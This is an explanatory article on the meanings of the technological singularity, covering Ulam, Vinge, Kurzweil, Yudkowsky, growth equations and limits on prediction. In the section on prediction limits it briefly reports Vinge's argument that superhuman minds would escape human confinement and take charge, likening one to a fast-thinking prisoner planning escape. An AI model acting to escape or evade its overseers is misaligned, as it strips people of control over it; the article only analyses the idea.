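# The Singularity: what the term means, from intelligence explosion to the merging of human and machine minds and of physical and virtual reality

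## Where the term comes from and the five things it has meant

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed turning point in history that technology would bring about. Most people who write about it expect minds far more intelligent than anyone alive today, either machines or enhanced people, and a larger break with the past than farming or the Industrial Revolution. Beyond that, they disagree about what the word means. The capital letter distinguishes the event from the singularities of mathematics and physics, from which writers borrowed the name.

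The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave one of the broadest definitions in *Reinventing humanity*, an essay for the magazine *The Futurist* (Kurzweil, 2006). He described a future period in which technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. People would combine their brain power with that of computers. Together with a sudden rise in machine intelligence and advances in genetics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), this merger would produce a world with "no distinction between the biological and the mechanical, or between physical and virtual reality". Illness, hunger and pollution would disappear, and people would live as long as they chose. He calls the arrival of that world the Singularity.

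Kurzweil expects the same machines to erase both distinctions. These are nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream, which would enter the brain and interact with its nerve cells. They would add fast connections to the brain's slow ones and link it to artificial intelligence (AI). They would also generate virtual reality from inside the nervous system, engaging every sense so that a person perceives and acts in a computer-generated environment as if present there. Nanotechnology would also let people reshape their physical bodies at will, as they could already do in virtual environments. None of this appears in the earliest text to use the word, which is almost fifty years older.

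### Ulam's report of a conversation

That text is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the Hungarian-American mathematician, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers and died on 8 February 1957. Ulam, his friend for 25 years, wrote it for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed, he wrote, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. The idea takes up one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines.

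Later writers often treat the sentence as von Neumann's exact words, or even as something he published. They all rely on Ulam's memoir, which the journal received a year to the day after von Neumann's death. Some weeks earlier, Ulam (1957) had sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, describing it in the accompanying letter as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. Ulam printed the sentence without quotation marks, although he had used them for another of von Neumann's remarks just before it in the same paragraph. "Singularity" may have been von Neumann's word, or it may have been Ulam's summary of what they had discussed.

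Later writers attributed the sentence more directly to von Neumann. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who brought it to a wide readership in 1993, still said that Ulam had paraphrased von Neumann. Kurzweil's 2005 book presents a shortened version as a quotation from von Neumann and omits the opening words, which show that the sentence reports a conversation. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden 2016), a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, goes further and credits von Neumann with forecasting the event.

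### Mathematical singularities and black holes

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity in an equation becomes infinite or undefined. For example, the expression 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. It equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it can be made larger than any given number by choosing x close enough to zero. At zero it has no value. If x is the time left before some date, 1/x grows without limit as the date approaches. A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, also becomes enormous, but it remains finite on every date.

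"Essential singularity", the phrase in Ulam's memoir, is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, but he gives no sign of using the phrase in this strict sense.

Singularities appear in physicists' theory of gravity. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity*, the theory predicts that the whole mass of a black hole collapses into a vanishingly small volume, where gravitational attraction approaches infinity and the equations stop giving meaningful results. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that both the laws of science and our ability to predict would fail at such a point. Around it lies the event horizon, the boundary from within which not even light can escape, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. The centre and the horizon suit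 different comparisons, because the known rules stop working at the centre but may still hold just beyond the horizon, even though an outside observer cannot see there.

### Vinge and superhuman intelligence

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the word its modern use. He said in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published a short opinion piece on the subject in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. This piece is the dictionary's earliest example, and Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at the subject in print.

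In the *Omni* piece, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the resulting turn in history to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" because nobody could see into it beforehand and people would no longer understand the world that followed. He complained that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

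Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Most later writers cite this text, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. The paper quotes Ulam's sentence and the British statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion". In the 2001 interview, Vinge mentions the von Neumann memoir in connection with his search for precursors while writing this paper. This suggests, but does not prove, that he had arrived at the word independently a decade before.

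He did not think von Neumann had meant the same thing. Ulam's sentence seemed to him to be about ordinary technical progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would merely receive more technical riches than they could absorb. He saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
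- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his timing mainly on hardware's steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the less obvious routes intelligence amplification (IA) and thought they were probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain.

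Vinge (2010) kept the dates but revised the list. He no longer gave biology its own entry, and he added "Digital Gaia", a single network of sensors, processors and moving parts spread through people's bodies and all their artefacts. He considered the number of routes among the best reasons to expect the Singularity, because it did not depend on any single project succeeding.

Present-day writers usually divide the machine route into two steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Vinge had little doubt that superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, but neither definition includes that prediction, and AGI could exist without a Singularity in his sense. He also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman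 mind would be a human-level mind running a million times faster, while strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce one, because a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight.

Vinge gave two reasons for the word "singularity" in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, adding that nothing there need become infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Eden holds that the term comes from black holes and not from mathematics. This fits the *Omni* piece, which mentions only the black hole, but not Vinge's later explanation. Eden's account fits Ulam even less well, since he was writing in a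 mathematical journal some years before physicists took up the phrase "black hole".

### Kurzweil and the merger

Kurzweil shifted the term's meaning from superhuman machines to a joint future of humans and machines. In *The Singularity*, a piece for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) described a merger of human and machine intelligence that would create something bigger than itself. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calls the Singularity the culmination of the merger between human biology and technology, after which no distinction will remain "between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality". The 2006 essay repeats this almost word for word.

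Accelerating technical change drives all this, and Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He acknowledges that the growth is exponential and so never reaches a mathematical singularity. He says the rates will stay finite but will look like a vertical line and a rupture in history to people without enhancement. In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil (2005) puts a limit on the process: a universe saturated with intelligence could perform about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second.

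The event horizon is the part of the metaphor that remains. When the writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special point on it, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the curve is smooth and that the Singularity is "not a discrete event". He wrote that the comparison was with the horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult, but in his view not impossible, to see. Physicists reason about the inside of black holes without having been there, and he claims he can do the same for the world after the Singularity, which much of his writing describes. This makes his horizon much easier to see past than the one in Vinge's *Omni* piece.

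Kurzweil and Vinge also differ on timing, with Kurzweil describing a period and Vinge usually a point or an event, though Vinge allowed for both. In comments he added to his essay in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he contrasted a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, with a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which would give people time to plan and experiment.

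### The five senses

By 2006 the word had at least five meanings. The conditions in the last column of the table follow from the definitions. They are looser than ideal because the definitions were written as descriptions rather than tests.

| Sense | Definition | Main author | What would count as its having happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly | Kurzweil, with Ulam as forerunner | Output, computing power or invention grows many times faster than in any earlier period, and ordinary life changes with it |
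| Limit on prediction | A point beyond which people today cannot foresee or understand events | Vinge | Superhuman minds direct events, and unaided people can no longer forecast or follow the main course of them |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines design more capable successors, and machine intelligence rises rapidly as a result | Good | AI systems do the designing, and capability climbs far above the human level at a pace that human engineers could not have set |
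| Merger of human and machine minds | Human and machine thinking join so closely that the two no longer work as separate minds | Kurzweil | People think with machine parts that nobody can separate from the rest of their thinking |
| Loss of the distinction between physical and virtual reality | Nothing any longer sets the two apart | Kurzweil | A person using every sense cannot tell a computer-generated environment from a physical one |

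Kurzweil's last two senses are both ambiguous. He argues in the 2006 essay that machine intelligence should count as human because a human civilisation produced it. On that reasoning, one could declare the difference between human and machine abolished without connecting any brain to a computer, so the table uses the stricter condition. "No distinction" between physical and virtual reality may mean that people cannot tell the two apart, or that the two do not differ. These are separate claims, because a perfect forgery and its original are still two paintings even if no expert can tell which is which. The table uses the weaker claim, that people cannot tell physical from virtual reality.

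The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known attempt to sort the meanings out. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong one:

- Accelerating Change holds at its core that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, from which one can predict when particular technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil here.
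- The Event Horizon school, Vinge's, expects smarter minds to make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, since one would have to be as intelligent as those minds to know what they will do.
- Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Minds that can improve intelligence will use the gain to improve it further, and in the strong version each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until superintelligence results.

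These are the first three senses in the table. Yudkowsky observes that their core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone might, for example, describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They would be predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable, and assuming that progress keeps its old pace when the Intelligence Explosion school expects much faster minds to speed it up. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, but it does less to separate the other two schools. Yudkowsky gives no example of a clash between them, and Vinge's 1993 paper combines them. In it, more intelligent entities create still more intelligent ones at shortening intervals, and people cannot see past the result.

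Yudkowsky's scheme leaves out the merging of human and machine minds and of physical and virtual reality, although Kurzweil had predicted both in his book two years earlier. It mentions brain-computer interfaces only as one way to raise intelligence. Yudkowsky does not discuss the omission, but he says that most other definitions he has heard lack separate premises and conclusions, and that a school of thought needs an argument. Kurzweil's last two senses would probably fail that requirement as they stand, because they describe a state of the world, and the reasons for expecting it come from the claim about growth.

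Eden sorts the same literature differently. He finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account, although superintelligence is missing from Ulam's sentence. He then divides the accounts into a singularity of artificial minds, which writers often present as a threat to human existence, and a singularity of enhanced human beings, which they usually present as an escape from disease and ageing. The second is close to Kurzweil's merger of human and machine minds. Virtual reality is absent from Eden's scheme too.

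## The Singularity as accelerating growth

Of the five senses, growth has the most explicit argument behind it. Eden and colleagues set out this argument from acceleration in 2012, with three premises:

- Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
- There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
- If it does, technology will become powerful enough to transform human bodies, minds and societies radically.

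The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely.

Growth can accelerate in a weak or a strong sense. An economy that grows by 2 per cent every year accelerates in the weak sense, because it adds more output each year than the year before. Growth accelerates in the strong sense only if the percentage itself rises. The first premise is much easier to defend in the weak sense, but rich countries are used to steady 2 per cent growth, and few people would expect it to lead to a Singularity.

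### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims acceleration in the strong sense. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, the products of one stage help to make the next, so progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of growth. Each method, or "paradigm", eventually exhausts its potential, and another replaces it.

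Kurzweil supports this with a timeline. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, and the main animal body plans took tens of millions. Sharp stone edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A smooth doubling every ten years gives closer to 15,000. The larger problem is that progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can check either figure.

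To measure growth in computing, Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation, on 49 well-known calculators and computers. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these, so Kurzweil argued that its end, which he expected by 2019, would not stop the growth. He projected that $1,000 would buy the processing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

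Kurzweil also derived the curve from a small model. It assumes that knowledge of how to build computers determines their power, and that more powerful computers add to that knowledge faster. These assumptions alone give ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil made an algebraic error in deriving this result, so the exponent in his final formula rises only with the square of time. His assumptions do give an exponentially rising growth rate when solved correctly, but only while spending keeps growing exponentially.

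The price of computing has since fallen more slowly than Kurzweil projected. His fitted formula implies that speed per dollar would be doubling about every 11 months by 2020. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that it doubled about every two and a half years. Graphics processors are not the machines Kurzweil plotted, and specialised AI chips may have improved faster. Still, the finding suggests exponential growth without the rising rate he saw in the twentieth century.

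### Exponential, singular and doubly exponential growth

Economists often model growth that feeds on itself with the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>. A is the quantity that grows, such as technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the current level of A speeds up further growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes how growth depends on r. If r is 0, growth is linear. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, and if r is 1, it is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which Ord calls singular growth.

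Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. With r = 1, A grows at a steady 10 per cent a year and reaches 1.65 at year 5 and 2.46 at year 9. With r = 2, growth also starts at 10 per cent a year, but the rate rises in proportion to A. At year 5, A is 2 and growing at 20 per cent a year, and the two curves still look much alike. At year 9, A is 10 and growing at 100 per cent a year, and at year 10 it becomes infinite.

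Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. His example is dA/dt = kA log A, which gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. A must start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and A would not grow. With k again at 0.1 and a start at 2, A reaches about 168 after 20 years, 1.1 million after 30 and a 45-digit number after 50. An ordinary exponential from the same start reaches 297 after 50 years.

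The time that each doubling takes explains the difference.

| Equation, with k = 0.1 | Start | First four doublings, in years | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = kA (exponential) | 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | Unlimited |
| dA/dt = kA log A (doubly exponential) | 2 | 6.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.2 | Unlimited |
| dA/dt = kA<sup>2</sup> (singular) | 1 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 | 10 years |

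With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds ten years. In doubly exponential growth, the doubling times also shrink, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord cites, Kurzweil called the doubly exponential form more plausible than equations with r above 1 and doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. A natural interpretation of this form is that A is the number of researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers doubly exponential growth a narrow zone between exponential and singular growth that is easily lost if ideas become harder to find, but widens if each pass round the feedback loop takes some minimum time.

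### World population and the date of 13 November 2026

The best-known case of apparently singular growth is the human population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit gave r = 2.01, meaning that the population's growth rate had risen almost exactly in proportion to its size. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, and it reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years.

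The three argued that cooperation explains the pattern. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, which slows population growth, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. They wrote that future generations would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction. According to the Argentine news report *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (Canal 26, 2026), he did not mean the date literally. The date marked the point where his formula stopped making physical sense, and he used it to warn about a trend that people could still change.

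The formula predicted world population well for three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987, Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula's curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the date it predicted.

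By then, however, the population boom had already peaked, in the early 1960s according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, whereas the formula required growth to keep speeding up, to 2.7 per cent a year in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The population had been above the curve, so it took some time to fall below it. IBTimes UK dates the divergence to about 1993, and the physics blog Mokslas plius, in *End of the world in 2026?*, to around 2000. The formula gives some 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the actual number.

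The population had boomed because better medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive. Once more children survived, families had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. The growth curve had closely fitted the data for about a hundred generations, but it stopped fitting within two, and nothing about the earlier fit had indicated that this would happen.

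The economist Michael Kremer found a similar pattern over a much longer period. His 1993 study, as Ord summarises it, covered the past million years and found that growth rates had risen substantially, roughly in proportion to population. Kremer modelled this with linked equations for population and technology, which produced singular growth in both. In such models, more people make more discoveries, and better technology supports more people. His findings are good evidence for the first premise in its strong sense, at least over very long periods. They are weaker evidence for the second, because prosperity stopped producing larger families. The old acceleration could resume only if something replaced population growth, and in current models the replacement is usually AI systems that do research.

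### Milestones chosen to fit the curve

Kurzweil's long timeline may appear to show accelerating change because people who list the great events of history know the recent past in more detail. They can list the aeroplane, the computer and the web for the twentieth century, but perhaps only one or two events for a hundred thousand years of the Stone Age. The gaps between listed events would then shrink towards the present even if change were not accelerating, a problem that does not affect population counts.

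In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists from other people and institutions, which showed much the same acceleration. This answers the suspicion that he had picked the events himself, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the compilers may share. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev later fitted an equation to Kurzweil's milestones and obtained a mathematical singularity in 2029. The bias alone would put the singularity at about the time the lists were drawn up, and on a timeline of billions of years, 2029 is practically that time.

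### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

One objection to the second premise is that growth runs into limits. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until food and space run short, and then their numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, calls exponential growth unsustainable in practice and argues that Kurzweil's forecasts become absurd if taken literally. He takes Kurzweil to expect one doubling of progress in 14 years, another in seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, at which point progress would become infinite, which is more than Kurzweil claimed. But the objection about limits also applies to ordinary exponential growth.

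Early data cannot show whether growth will reach a limit. Changing the exponential equation to dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) makes growth stop at a ceiling K, but when A is a hundredth of K, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without the ceiling. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to Vinge, wrote that a simple "resistive term" can also remove any singularity and that such terms always exist. In the example with r = 2, subtracting 0.0001A<sup>3</sup> from the right-hand side slows growth by 1 per cent when A is 10 and stops it at 1,000.

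Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, including Moore's law, but says that a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens, as had happened at least four times in computing. He also argues that human ingenuity and existing tools are not scarce in the way that food is for rabbits. He accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit but does not expect growth to approach it this century. However, four replacements are few to infer a law from, and a series of S-curves may itself form a larger S-curve. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that technological change as a whole follows such a curve. Korotayev similarly interprets the dates near 2029 as the point when acceleration gives way to slowing.

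Ord gives a better defence of these growth models. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes a quantity will become infinite. A singular curve can still be a good model if it fits the early part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives. If the quantity's upper limit is many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the model could describe most of an enormous change before it failed. The main question is then how high that limit is, which cannot be determined from the shape of the curve so far.

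### Where on an exponential a Singularity could fall

Kurzweil accepted Kelly's objection that an exponential curve has no special point. Moving the curve forward in time has the same effect as stretching it vertically, so the "knee" where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the chart. A chart of computing power that ended in 1950 would have shown a steep rise just before 1950. Kurzweil instead dates the Singularity by comparing machines with people. In his 2005 book, he chose 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. The factor of a billion was his choice, and a lower threshold would give an earlier date. In the same book, he expected machines to overtake the combined computing capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, which would put the Singularity more than ten years earlier.

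Any such threshold also depends on the third premise, that enough growth in technology will transform everything else. Kurzweil himself says that a computer with the processing power of a brain would also need the right software to have a person's abilities. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus modeled how faster computing would affect the economy. In his model, rapid improvement in computing sets off ever faster economic growth only if information can readily replace the other things that people buy and that firms use in production. If it cannot, the slowly improving parts of the economy hold back the rest, since a house, for example, still needs land and materials however cheap computing becomes.

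Nordhaus then looked for signs of the acceleration in economic statistics. The share of income going to owners of capital was rising, as his model predicts for an approaching Singularity, but productivity growth was not speeding up. He concluded that the Singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, so they cannot show whether those systems will change the result. Economists can repeat his tests as new figures appear, which they cannot do with a timeline of milestones.

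## The Singularity as a limit on prediction

In Vinge's sense of the word, the Singularity is the point beyond which people can no longer use growth curves or other existing models to predict the future. His 1993 paper calls it "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A model here can be any regularity that people use to make predictions, from population statistics to a novelist's sense of how societies behave. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he could offer only an analogy to the rise of humankind.

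Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which Vinge reckoned lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

Vinge later made a more modest claim, in reply to comments on his idea that the economist Robin Hanson collected from 13 of the 34 people he had invited for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Vinge (1998) wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Such progress would make forecasting harder but would not stop it as an opaque wall would. He added that this did not settle what the later world would be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about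 it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge but complained, in a message that Hanson answered during the same discussion, that the claim was too abstract to debate until someone stated assumptions that others could challenge. The argument needs at least four:

- Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human being.
- Those minds will decide the main course of events.
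- A mind cannot foresee what a much more intelligent mind will do.
- People who cannot foresee what the deciding minds will do cannot foresee the main course of events.

If all four premises are true, people today cannot foresee the main course of events after superhuman minds appear. Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence support the first premise. He argued that the new minds would take charge because people could not keep them confined. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has years to plan an escape while minutes pass outside. He also did not expect governments to stop people from building such minds, because the commercial and military advantages would be too great. The other two premises are about prediction and are easier to test.

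### Actions, outcomes and concepts

People can fail to predict the future in at least three ways:

- They may not know which particular actions someone will take.
- They may not know the outcome to which those actions will lead.
- They may lack the concepts to describe what happens, so that they could not even state the correct forecast.

The three can be distinguished using chess. A novice playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could make the same moves, and so would play as well as Deep Blue. This is a good argument for the premise that we cannot foresee what a more intelligent mind will do, as long as "what it will do" means its particular actions.

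But the novice can predict that the grandmaster will win. Even someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can predict this from the players' ratings. The Elo system estimates players' strength from their past results, and its standard formula gives a player rated 1,000 points above an opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−1000/400</sup>), or about 99.7 per cent of the available points. As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player can be surer of the result, despite usually understanding less of the game.

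People may also lack the concepts they need to explain or predict an outcome. In chess, zugzwang is a position in which every legal move harms a player who would be safe if allowed to pass. A novice who doesn't know the idea may watch the grandmaster make a quiet king move, see the defence collapse and be unable to say what went wrong. The novice could still have predicted the defeat, but someone who didn't know what checkmate was could not even have stated that prediction.

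The premise that links actions to the course of events is therefore false as stated. Not knowing what someone will do prevents us from predicting the outcome only under further conditions, most importantly that we also don't know their goal. The novice knows that the grandmaster wants to win. If the grandmaster were secretly letting a child win, the ratings would not help predict the result. Ratings also summarise many past games, and no such record exists for superintelligences.

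Intelligence can make an outcome easier to predict when the goal is known. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points" at which an imperceptible difference decides what follows. One of his examples is a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside. Nobody can predict which way it will fall, even though no superior mind is involved. But if a sufficiently capable person wants the rock in the left-hand valley, it will probably end up there, and anyone who knows that goal can predict the result.

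### Physical limits and known goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in Hanson's collection, objected that Vinge's claim was much stronger than it looked, because it implied that knowledge of the world after the Singularity was impossible, not just scarce. Bostrom thought he could already predict some features of that world. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that the builders could influence a superintelligence's values. Only a few sets of values would then be likely, and a forecaster could list the state of the world that each would lead towards.

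Physical limits also apply to any mind. The futurist Max More pointed out in the same discussion that a very fast thinker would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. These delays give people some grounds for predicting how quickly things can change.

The best reply is that such limits leave most questions open. A novice can know every rule of chess and still not know the next move. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take about four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, but that limit does not determine whether any people will be alive to send one. Our list of physical limits may also be wrong. Physicists in the late nineteenth century calculated that the Sun could have been shining for only tens of millions of years, because they did not know about nuclear reactions.

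Predicting from goals has a similar weakness. Bostrom's argument works only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and he set aside the possibility of a serious mistake. Vinge doubted that they could do this safely. He thought that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. Bostrom granted that knowing a goal might not be enough. If a superintelligence wanted the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, people might be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter would achieve this, or to imagine how the resulting experiences would feel. Bostrom's objection refutes the claim that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted, but it gives much less reason to think that people could foresee what they would most want to know,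 such as whether they would survive.

### People of the past and goldfish

Nobody in the Middle Ages foresaw the present world either, but historians do not divide the past into a series of Singularities. The futurist Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's contributors, thought that most people had already reached the point where they could not predict the future. He argued that nobody had an adequate model of how ideas, technology and society interact, so a future with more and smarter machines would change faster but look about equally confusing to them.

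Vinge's defenders can answer that failing to predict something differs from being unable to understand it. A farmer from 1800 could not have predicted air travel but would grasp the main idea after an hour at an airport. A goldfish would not understand air travel even after years in a tank there. Vinge, as Hanson quotes him, compared people's position to that of goldfish. If the comparison is right, the Singularity would differ from every earlier change in history because people could not understand it even if it were explained to them.

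Hanson disagreed with the goldfish comparison. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and he saw no reason to rank all minds on a single scale where each cannot understand those far above it. Human language and reasoning are general enough to express a huge range of ideas, including new ones. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work. Groups of people also manage systems too complex for any one member to understand. Hanson saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a sharp horizon. He asked Vinge to disown the idea of an opaque wall because it discouraged intelligent people from thinking about what might come after.

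Hanson's argument is persuasive about what people could understand given enough time and a willing teacher, but they might have neither. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, so any explanation it gave would be far out of date before people had absorbed it. People could then understand each event in principle but be unable to keep up with events as they happened. This limit comes from speed, so it would apply even if the faster mind had no concepts beyond our own. Vinge's stronger claim, that a better kind of mind would have ideas people could never acquire, has little support beyond the comparison with animals.

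### A horizon that recedes

If people can always see about 30 years ahead, they can see to 2056 from 2026 and to 2066 from 2036. They never reach the limit of their foresight, so it cannot be an event. Kevin Kelly makes a similar objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his website, The Technium, in 2006 and reposted 20 years later. He calls the Singularity a mirage that moves with us. Chislenko likewise preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and a changing position.

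Vinge's horizon would get closer over time instead of receding, because he tied it to the arrival of superhuman minds. If they arrived in 2040, the horizon would be 14 years away in 2026 and four years away in 2036. Vinge saw science-fiction writers' trouble seeing ahead as a sign that the distance was already shrinking. This is weak evidence, since their trouble may reflect a change in what they found plausible rather than in what anyone could predict.

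Whether the horizon recedes also depends on the observer. People who enhanced their own minds as quickly as machines improved might always understand the next step, so for them the horizon would keep moving away. For people without enhancement, it would stay in place until they reached it. Kelly could then be right about the first group and Vinge about the second.

Kelly also objects that people can perceive a great transition only after it is over. Language changed human life completely, but he thinks the people who acquired it experienced no break. He imagines a caveman at a campfire telling his friends that they are all talking, and the friends asking what he means.

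### Crossing an event horizon without noticing

Bostrom made a similar point in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk were saying that the Singularity had arrived. In remarks to Business Insider, reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compared it to falling into a black hole. At some point the traveller crosses the event horizon and is "henceforth forever separated from the rest of the universe", but everything seems the same as before. People might therefore be unable to tell exactly when they had entered the Singularity.

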